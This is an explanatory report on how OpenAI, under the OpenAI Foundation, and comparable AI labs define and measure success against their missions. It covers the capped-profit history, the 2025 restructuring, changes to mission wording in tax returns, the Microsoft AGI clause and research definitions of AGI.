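# How AI labs with nonprofit governance define and measure success against their missions

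## How a charity came to control an AI company

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Both have the same stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually, though OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, its Charter, defines it by performance at economically valuable work. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable mission but protects it differently.

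An ordinary company can judge its performance largely by its profits, but a company with a mission like OpenAI's also needs another test, and someone with the standing to act if the company fails it. Lawyers, regulators and the companies themselves still disagree about what the test should be and who should apply it.

### Charities and public benefit corporations

In the United States, a charity is an organisation, usually a nonprofit corporation, that exists for a charitable purpose such as education, science or the relief of poverty. It can earn money, pay salaries and hold shares in a business, but it has no shareholders or other owners, and it may not hand its surplus to insiders. In return for binding itself to its purpose, it gets privileges, mainly exemption from income tax. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) likens this arrangement to a contract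 between OpenAI and two states, Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors stray from its mission, and the people it exists to help usually have no right to sue. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is responsible for supervising it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a group of legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff, addresses the attorneys general of California and Delaware as OpenAI's "primary regulators", with the power to protect its purpose on behalf of the public.

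A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has shareholders, pays tax and can list on a stock exchange. Unlike the directors of other for-profit companies, its directors must, under Delaware law, balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents this as a freedom to pursue profit and the public benefit at the same time. The law attaches no weights to the three interests, so directors could favour the public benefit in one decision and the stockholders in the next, and comply both times. A charity's directors must put its purpose first, and much of the dispute over OpenAI's change of form is about that difference.

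### From donations to capped profit

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group, free of any "need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, pledged $1 billion. By its own later count, OpenAI raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud (OpenAI, 2024). The total was roughly $240 million, about a quarter of the pledge.

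The founders had thought that progress would depend more on good ideas than on supercomputers. They changed their minds, and by 2019 they estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Donors were not going to give that much, and although investors might, a charity has no shares to sell them.

OpenAI got around this by setting up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" partnership that could take investors' money and give employees a stake while the nonprofit's board kept control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors could earn returns up to a ceiling, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the ceiling with each investor. It was 100 times the investment in the first round, and OpenAI expected it to be lower in later rounds.

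TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after collecting $1 billion. If that investment returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI raised a little over $100 million in that first round, so the combined cap for its investors was above $10 billion. Some observers in 2019 thought the cap was so generous that OpenAI would end up no different from any other AI startup.

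The cap was one of several safeguards. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions on payouts. Investors and employees also signed an agreement, which opened with a large warning box, accepting that the partnership's duty to the Charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.

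OpenAI said then that it would focus on research rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. It kept to this plan for about a year. To raise more money, it had to show that it could earn some, and in 2020 it released its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people were using it each week. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power over the company to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days.

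### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the nonprofit would give up its controlling role. Not For Private Gain later described the proposal as a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

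OpenAI gave two main reasons. Investors on the scale it now needed wanted ordinary shares, and under the existing structure the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The second reason is odd given the purple box, because in 2019 OpenAI had presented that same restriction as the point of the design.

Researchers, civic groups and the two attorneys general objected to the plan, and in May 2025 the company dropped the central part of it. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but that it would still remove the profit cap. Altman explained in a letter to employees that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but made less sense with many strong competitors. Page Hedley, a former employee who had signed the open letter, told Frazier that the reversal had little effect on his concerns. He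 argued that OpenAI had been under a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit, and that a PBC has no such obligation by default.

The company completed the change on 28 October 2025, subject to conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's conditions are in a memorandum with the company, and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection. This report calls the two documents the restructuring agreements. The nonprofit, until then OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Fortune valued at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures imply that the whole company was worth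 about $500 billion.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace them at any time. Its 26% stake alone would not normally give it control. Its wealth and its authority are therefore separate, and in principle either could grow while the other shrinks.

Whether the Foundation got a fair price for giving up the cap is disputed. Every shareholder now holds ordinary stock with no ceiling, so the investor in the example above would keep all $3 billion, and the Foundation would gain only through the shares it owns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that the Foundation was selling its claim on the futures in which AGI goes well and the company is worth trillions, and that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares. The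 fair share depends on how likely one thinks those futures are and on the caps OpenAI had agreed with each investor.

OpenAI responds that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the higher the price is above that level. The Foundation therefore kept some of the extreme upside, but how much was unclear in October 2025 because OpenAI had not published the number of shares involved.

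A tax filing obtained by The New York Times has since given some idea of the Foundation's stake. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's account. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, which are presumably the warrant. If the equity was still 26% of the company, the two together came to about 31%. That is well short of Mowshowitz's figure of half, though the present value of a 15-year warrant is debatable.

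The stake has kept growing in value. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion and put the Foundation's holding at more than $180 billion. New shares dilute the old ones, so the Foundation's percentage is probably now below 26. In June OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to list its shares (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), a few weeks after a judge dismissed a suit by Musk that a jury found he had brought too late. In November investors were reportedly valuing the company at $1.25 trillion, and it planned to list in 2027, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

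### Other developers

Few AI companies are nonprofits or benefit corporations. The Information, a technology news outlet, found four among the 96 US startups in its database of generative AI companies. A corporate lawyer told the outlet that such structures create friction for investors.

No charity controls Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of its directors, and their share of the board was designed to grow over time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people without a financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the directors chosen by the trust now make up a majority of the board. Stockholders elect the others.

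Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, is closer to OpenAI in structure. A charity, the Mozilla Foundation, wholly owns the Mozilla Corporation, and Mozilla lists an AI company, Mozilla AI, in the same family of organisations. Unlike OpenAI, Mozilla (2025) describes success as a "double bottom line", meaning that its products must advance its aims for the internet and it must grow financially so that it can continue. The comparison is limited because Mozilla makes open-source tools for AI developers, is not trying to build AGI, and has never had to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from people who expect the money back.

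### The measurement problem

For OpenAI to achieve its mission, AGI has to exist, it has to bring benefit, and the benefit has to reach everyone. Nobody can observe any of this before AGI exists, and whether it benefits people, and whether the benefit reaches everyone, could take years longer to show.

OpenAI has changed its view of when its mission produces benefits. In 2019 it expected them to come after AGI. By December 2024 it described the mission as "a continuous objective" and held that it had been delivering benefits since its first product. On that view, there is plenty to measure today. But the good that ChatGPT does is evidence about present-day AI, and supports only a guess about AGI. User satisfaction in 2026 has little bearing on two of the dangers OpenAI listed in 2019: machines pursuing goals that their operators specified badly, and an economy that grows out of control without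 improving human lives.

The founders also did not know what they were going to build. Altman recalled in his 2025 letter that many people had imagined an oracle that would advise scientists and presidents and be kept in a few trusted hands. Measures of success designed for that oracle would not have included weekly users, and might well have counted wide public access as a failure.

In the meantime, an organisation has to rely on indicators and milestones. An indicator is a quantity that people observe as a sign of progress toward something they cannot measure directly. Indicators can mislead. OpenAI's founding announcement cited a classic case from AI, in which researchers expected that a machine able to play chess would teach them how to build human-level intelligence, but instead they got a way of searching through a huge number of moves. A milestone is a defined event that either has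 or has not happened by a given date. The Foundation's warrant contains a very clear one, the tenfold rise in share price. Anyone will be able to check in 2040 whether it has happened, and the price will show what investors think OpenAI is worth.

People who evaluate charities distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact when they measure benefit. An output is what an organisation produces, such as a chatbot that more than 900 million people use each week (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). An outcome is what changes for the people who receive it, such as a student passing an exam that she had been failing. Impact is how much of that change would not have happened otherwise. If the student would have learned as much from Google's chatbot, OpenAI's impact on her result is zero.

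Outputs are easy to count, so company announcements are full of them. The Foundation's filing also lists outputs, with about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Impact is much harder to establish, especially for OpenAI. Altman defended ending the profit cap by pointing to the many strong companies now working on AGI. If he is right, users would have got a good part of what ChatGPT does for them anyway, and OpenAI's distinctive contribution must lie elsewhere, perhaps in safety or in who gets access.

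Even a good measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. If a lab ties its managers' pay to the number of weekly users, they will build a product that people find hard to put down, and the count will rise whether or not anyone is better off. A board can avoid this by attaching no consequences to its measures, but then it has no agreed grounds for overruling management when the numbers worsen.

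## What the mission statements say and how they have changed

Measuring OpenAI's success requires a statement of what it is trying to do. OpenAI has given several, in its certificate of incorporation, application for tax exemption, annual tax returns and Charter. They differ even on whether OpenAI is supposed to build AGI itself.

### The founding documents

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed to register it as a charity in California, includes the certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The certificate gives OpenAI's specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It adds that the technology will benefit the public, that OpenAI will "seek to open source" it "when applicable", and that OpenAI does not exist for anyone's private gain. The purpose clause does not mention AGI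 or safety.

OpenAI used more ambitious language in the application for tax exemption that it sent to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in September 2016. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the agency that it aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way that would probably do humanity the most good, and repeated from its 2015 announcement that it did not need to make a financial return. It also described sharing its research as central to the mission, though it would keep its intellectual property, so it had qualified its commitment to openness from the beginning. The IRS granted the exemption that November.

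### The tax returns

Most tax-exempt organisations have to file a public return called Form 990 every year, in which they briefly describe their mission or most significant activities. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Stated aim | Mention of safety | Main edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | |
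| 2018–2019 | Same | Same | Drops the sentence on community and openness |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and deploy "safe AI technology" | "Build" replaces "advance" |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely", and "safe AI technology" | Adds "safely" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | Cuts everything else |

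The sentence that OpenAI dropped in its 2018 return had said that it wanted to build AI as part of a larger community and to share its plans and capabilities openly. The tax year is a little misleading because OpenAI files each return long after the year ends. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* dates the filing of the 2018 return to 15 November 2019. OpenAI had set up its capped-profit partnership eight months earlier and was already taking investors' money.

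The 2021 edit changed OpenAI's stated role as well as its name for the technology. Until then, OpenAI had described itself as advancing a field and helping the world to make AI safe. The new statement said OpenAI would build general-purpose AI and make it safe itself. The edit also removed a qualification, changing AI that was "most likely to benefit" humanity to AI that "benefits humanity".

In its tax returns through 2023, OpenAI kept the phrase about being free of any need to generate financial return. By then it had been selling products for three years. In its 2024 return, it removed that phrase, the aim of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, and every mention of safety.

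The return for 2025 became public in December 2026. News coverage, such as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), focused on the Foundation's wealth. The mission seems unchanged. In the March 2026 *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Bret Taylor, the Foundation's board chair, stated it in the same single sentence and called it "a multi-faceted endeavor."

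### The Charter

OpenAI used the one-sentence mission in its Charter in 2018, about seven years before putting it on its tax return. During that time, the mission on its website differed from the one on its tax forms.

Most of the short Charter is about how OpenAI will pursue the mission. Its principles come under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. It commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and it states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also says that OpenAI expects to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons. The change in the 2018 tax return is consistent with this expectation.

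The Charter therefore contains much of what the current mission sentence leaves out. How much that helps depends on how firmly the Charter binds OpenAI.

### The dispute over "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed that the word "safely" was missing from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return for 2024. He took the deletion as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profit above the safety of its products. He argued that the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group would be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it, and he blamed the attorneys general of California and Delaware for letting this happen.

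Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, an article for Fortune, wrongly reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return. The word first appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, and OpenAI repeated it for 2023. The return for 2020 includes the phrase "safe AI technology" but not the word "safely". The mission statement for 2021, which the nonprofit database Intellispect reproduces, does not contain the word either. Gioino's own year-by-year list matches the returns and contradicts her claim. The list also shows six versions of the mission, which makes five changes rather than the six in the headline.

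So the word "safely" appeared in two of the nine returns, while the first eight all mentioned safe AI in some form. Ebrahim's complaint is still valid after this correction, because OpenAI did remove a theme that had been there from the start.

OpenAI says its mission has not changed in substance. Taylor wrote in May 2025 that "our mission remains the same". That month, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the whole enterprise would remain committed to "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity". Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation for an earlier rewording: "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

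It is reasonable to argue that the sentence already implies safety, because an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. Some officials read it that way. The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) referred to OpenAI's "public safety mission" when it announced its conditions for the restructuring. The return for 2024 also keeps the old language further down, where OpenAI cites the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" to explain why it formed the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees its safety decisions.

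But an implied duty is weaker than a stated one. The word "safely" limits how OpenAI may produce benefits. Without it, a board that wanted to release a risky model could more easily argue that the model still "benefits" humanity because the good it would do outweighs the expected harm.

OpenAI made another cut in the same return that has had less attention. In the 2022 return, it wrote that its related organisations were legally bound to pursue the mission, for example by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the 2024 return, it kept the legal obligation but dropped the part about safety and profit. Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring. Lawyers might well have made both cuts to match the form to the new structure, without anyone deciding to care less about safety, but the cuts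 still removed the sentences a critic would most want to quote.

### What legal weight the words carry

The mission line on a charity's tax return describes its legal purpose but does not set it, so deleting "safely" from that line did not release OpenAI from any duty it had elsewhere. The line still matters, because an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury and, as Willison points out, the IRS can use the line to judge whether the organisation is keeping to its mission.

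The certificate of incorporation sets OpenAI's purpose. The 2015 version "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to that purpose and required any assets left over if OpenAI closed to go to another charity or to a government. But the purpose itself could be changed. OpenAI's early bylaws made the directors its only members and gave members a vote on amendments, so directors could vote to change the purpose they were supposed to serve. OpenAI has since replaced the 2015 purpose with one about AGI.

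The restructuring agreements put the same mission into the certificates of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the two missions to be identical. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its mission, and the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before approving. The memorandum has no matching notice rule for the Foundation's own certificate, but OpenAI could not easily change one mission without the other because the two have to be identical.

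The Foundation and OpenAI Group have the same mission statement, but their directors have different duties. The Foundation's directors must act in support of the mission. OpenAI describes OpenAI Group as "required to advance its stated mission", but on ordinary business OpenAI Group's directors have only a PBC's duty to balance the mission against other interests, as OpenAI's lawyers explained to California. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not take stockholders' financial interests into account.

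This last rule is the best answer to Ebrahim, who mentions it but doubts that it will be enough. It is written into OpenAI Group's certificate and bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety. But it doesn't define how safe is safe enough, and the mission offers directors little guidance beyond the word "benefits". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had urged OpenAI to use the new company's certificate to spell out what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Those definitions would have given directors a standard to apply and let outsiders check decisions against it.

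The Charter has the most detail of these texts about safety and the sharing of benefits, but its legal force is the least certain. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, and says that it "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain (2026) reads this as an obligation to adopt the Charter's principles. That is a fair reading, because the attorney general stated that he was relying on OpenAI's representations, including this one. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the paragraph only requires the company to publish a document. The memorandum also leaves the Charter off its list of texts that OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to amend.

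### What the sentence commits OpenAI to

Taken literally, "ensure" makes OpenAI responsible for every AGI that anyone builds, though it cannot control what Google or a Chinese laboratory does with its own. Under the more modest original wording, OpenAI had to choose the way "most likely to benefit" humanity. An outsider could judge a board's decision by that standard on the day the board made it, using what the board knew, but whether OpenAI has ensured a result will be clear only afterwards. In practice, directors will probably treat "ensure" as a duty to do what they can, so they will still have to ask which option is most likely to benefit humanity.

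The word "benefits" implies a comparison, which could be between a world with AGI and a world without it, or between OpenAI's AGI and the one a rival would have built instead. The second standard is much easier to meet if the rival is bad enough, since even a mediocre result could then count as a success. OpenAI's lawyers relied on this standard in their letter to California, warning that AGI might otherwise end up in the hands of a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission.

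The phrase "all of humanity" might mean humanity in total or every human being. Suppose AGI makes seven billion people $1,000 a year richer and one billion people $2,000 a year poorer. Humanity as a whole gains $5 trillion a year, so the mission succeeds under the first meaning but fails under the second. Hardly any technology has benefited everyone, so a board would have good reason to prefer the first, looser meaning.

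The older returns included a separate goal of spreading benefits as widely and evenly as possible. An AGI that gave its owners a trillion dollars and everyone else one dollar would satisfy "benefits all of humanity" but fall far short of "evenly". The removal of "evenly" may matter more than the removal of "safely", which got more press attention. Readers can still infer safety from the word "benefits", but nothing left in the sentence implies an even share.

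Some outcomes, such as an AGI that killed or permanently disempowered most people, would be failures under any interpretation. If a small group kept nearly all the gains, OpenAI would have failed by the Charter's standard but perhaps not by the mission sentence alone. If nobody ever built AGI, the mission would be unfulfilled, but it is hard to say that OpenAI would have failed. It plainly would have failed under the wording it used on its tax returns from 2021 to 2023, which committed it to building general-purpose AI.

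### Building AGI and ensuring that it benefits people

The Charter says that OpenAI will try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which can happen whoever builds it. For the same reason, the Charter can include a promise to stop competing with another project in some circumstances, which would make no sense if OpenAI's purpose were to build AGI first.

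OpenAI often describes its mission as if it were to build AGI. In its 2021 return, according to the text on Intellispect, it called the mission "the development of artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity". Its lawyers' letter to California first describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but a few pages later says it is "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain objected to such descriptions, saying that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission.

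Suppose OpenAI's directors came to believe that waiting a year before training a more capable model would improve the odds of a good outcome for the world. If OpenAI's mission were to build AGI, waiting would set it back a year and the directors would need a strong reason to do it, whereas if the mission were to ensure that AGI benefits people, waiting would be progress and they would need a strong reason to go ahead. An organisation with the second mission might also do things that make little sense for a developer, such as paying for safety research that its rivals can use or lobbying for rules that slow everyone down, itself included.

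OpenAI argues in its Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal well with AGI's effects on society. A lab that falls behind has less influence over how others behave and less first-hand knowledge of the dangers. OpenAI's lawyers added that it would be less able to ensure beneficial AGI if it could not compete with better-funded companies.

This may be right, but it is a causal claim that could stop being true. If OpenAI's presence at the frontier mainly pushed its competitors to move faster, staying there would work against the mission. Neither the mission sentence nor the memorandum requires the Foundation to check periodically whether staying at the frontier helps or harms the mission. The question is also awkward for OpenAI because its investors want it to stay at the frontier anyway. A board that never asked the question would behave much like an ordinary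 technology company's board, and could truthfully say it was following the Charter.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by its promise to stop competing, and to describe how it has prepared to keep that promise. OpenAI's answer would be good evidence of which mission it thinks it has.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. "Responsible" describes the company's conduct, so outsiders can begin to assess it without waiting for AGI.

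The drawback is that Anthropic's commitment is narrower than OpenAI's. If a rival's AGI caused a disaster, Anthropic could say that it had kept to its own purpose, whereas OpenAI would have failed to ensure the outcome it promised. Under the Charter, a good outcome from someone else's AGI can fulfil OpenAI's mission, but it would not fulfil Anthropic's purpose in the same way. Anthropic's wording also gives it no obvious reason to stop developing AI if others were doing it better, except perhaps the word "responsible". Anthropic also has no charity above it whose directors must put the purpose first.

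Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The wording is close to Anthropic's, but the mission has no comparable legal structure behind it. Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation and could change the laboratory's mission without a charity's approval or 21 days' notice to an attorney general.

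## Deciding when AGI has arrived

OpenAI's mission is about AGI, so judging its success requires a way to tell whether AGI exists. At different times OpenAI has left that decision to its board, tied it to a profit figure in a contract with Microsoft, and given it to a panel of experts. It made no formal declaration of AGI under any of these arrangements, and since April 2026 no payment to Microsoft has depended on whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought it had.

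### The Charter's definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The test is performance at paid work, so a system could meet it without being conscious or reasoning the way people do. In principle, an outsider could apply the test by listing the kinds of work people are paid to do and checking how well AI does each one.

The outsider would have to settle several questions the Charter leaves open. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If desk work earned 45% of all wages, an AI that beat every desk worker at everything would still fail if "most" meant most wages, but would pass easily if only work done on a computer counted. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. What counts as "economically valuable" could also shift, because the price of a task falls once a machine can do it cheaply. If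 AI took over translation for pennies, translation would make up a smaller share of valuable work, and the AI's success would count for less. Fixing the list of jobs at some date would solve that, but the Charter doesn't specify a date.

OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a second, looser definition of AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet this definition and still do badly at many jobs, since jobs also require reliability, memory of recent events and often manual work.

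The Charter also doesn't specify who decides when AGI has arrived. In 2023, OpenAI's website stated that the nonprofit's six directors would decide, VentureBeat reported that November. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, saw the limit on directors' financial stakes as a safeguard. Still, three of the six directors were OpenAI executives, and by the end of that month, after the fight over Altman's dismissal, only one of the six remained on the board. OpenAI's current description of its structure lists the board's members and its power over appointments, but doesn't specify who decides that AGI has arrived.

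### The Microsoft clause

A great deal of money once depended on the decision that AGI had arrived. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies", according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI. OpenAI's website later explained that Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". This AGI clause protected the mission by keeping the most powerful technology from OpenAI's largest investor.

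OpenAI and Microsoft both had a strong interest in how AGI was defined. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between them had defined it in terms of profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

The figure makes sense as protection for investors, whose returns OpenAI had capped, though it looks arbitrary as a measure of intelligence. Under this definition, AGI could not end Microsoft's licence until OpenAI's systems were able to earn those investors their full return. A company with a mediocre product and many subscribers could pass this test of AGI, while a lab that gave away a superhuman system would fail. The reported wording, the "ability" to generate profits, also leaves unclear whether OpenAI would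 have had to earn the money or only show that it could.

It is also unclear how this threshold fitted with the board's role. In 2023, OpenAI said publicly that its directors would decide when AGI had been reached, using the Charter's definition. If The Information's account is right, the directors could have declared AGI in good faith under the Charter without the declaration having any effect under the contract.

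OpenAI and Microsoft both had a commercial interest in when AGI was declared, almost regardless of whether the declaration was correct. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, which would have freed it from its exclusive deals with Microsoft, and Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* noted that OpenAI might therefore benefit from playing down its old definition, but that the profit threshold might close this loophole because OpenAI was losing money. The Verge had also heard of a plan to combine OpenAI's language models and present the result as AGI, possibly to reach the goal sooner.

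### The expert panel

The two companies changed the procedure as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced that October, OpenAI would still make the declaration but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. The new terms also reduced what depended on the answer:

| | Earlier deal | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board; the 2023 contract reportedly added a profit threshold | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Nobody, for commercial purposes |
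| Microsoft's rights to models and products | End with AGI | Run through 2032, including models built after AGI | Run through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | | Runs until the panel verifies AGI | Runs through 2030 whatever happens, with a total cap |

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also have ended when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share was roughly 20%, according to Transformer. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, Microsoft's share would be $10 billion, so an argument that delayed the panel's decision by a year could have been worth about that much to Microsoft. The amount might have been lower, because the companies had also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period.

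Under the published terms, the panel could reject a declaration of AGI but not make one. This protected Microsoft against OpenAI announcing AGI too early, but it did not protect the public against OpenAI announcing it too late or never, which is the greater danger if AGI is supposed to trigger extra caution. The October terms also no longer served the clause's original purpose, since Microsoft would now keep its rights to models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".

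The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would apply or what AGI meant. On a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not share a definition or a timeline.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April they amended the contract. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Verge took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", as quoted by the newsletter TechTrenches.

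The amendment removed the main financial reason for either company to skew the definition of AGI. It also ended the only arrangement that would have required anyone outside OpenAI to examine the evidence and decide whether AGI had arrived.

### Definitions from researchers

Researchers have proposed definitions of AGI that no contract depends on. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes grades of AGI similar to the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The grades are based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "Emerging" AGI matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms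 everyone.

"Levels of AGI" classifies the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI and suggests that Competent AGI is closest to what many people had meant by the term "AGI". It rates systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them, so profits don't affect the rating. It treats autonomy separately because users choose how much freedom to give a capable system. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

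*Levels of AGI* did not come with a set of tests, so two people could apply it to the same model and disagree. Google DeepMind tried to address this in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing a system's results in each with the range of results among adults.

Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues had already produced a scorecard in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score and is divided into narrower skills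 with their own tests. A system that scores 100% meets their definition of AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
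| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Neither could reliably retain new information from one session to the next, as a new employee does. The paper warns that developers can disguise this weakness by giving a model a very large working memory or a search tool, which it calls "capability contortions". It also warns against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90% and still have something like amnesia.

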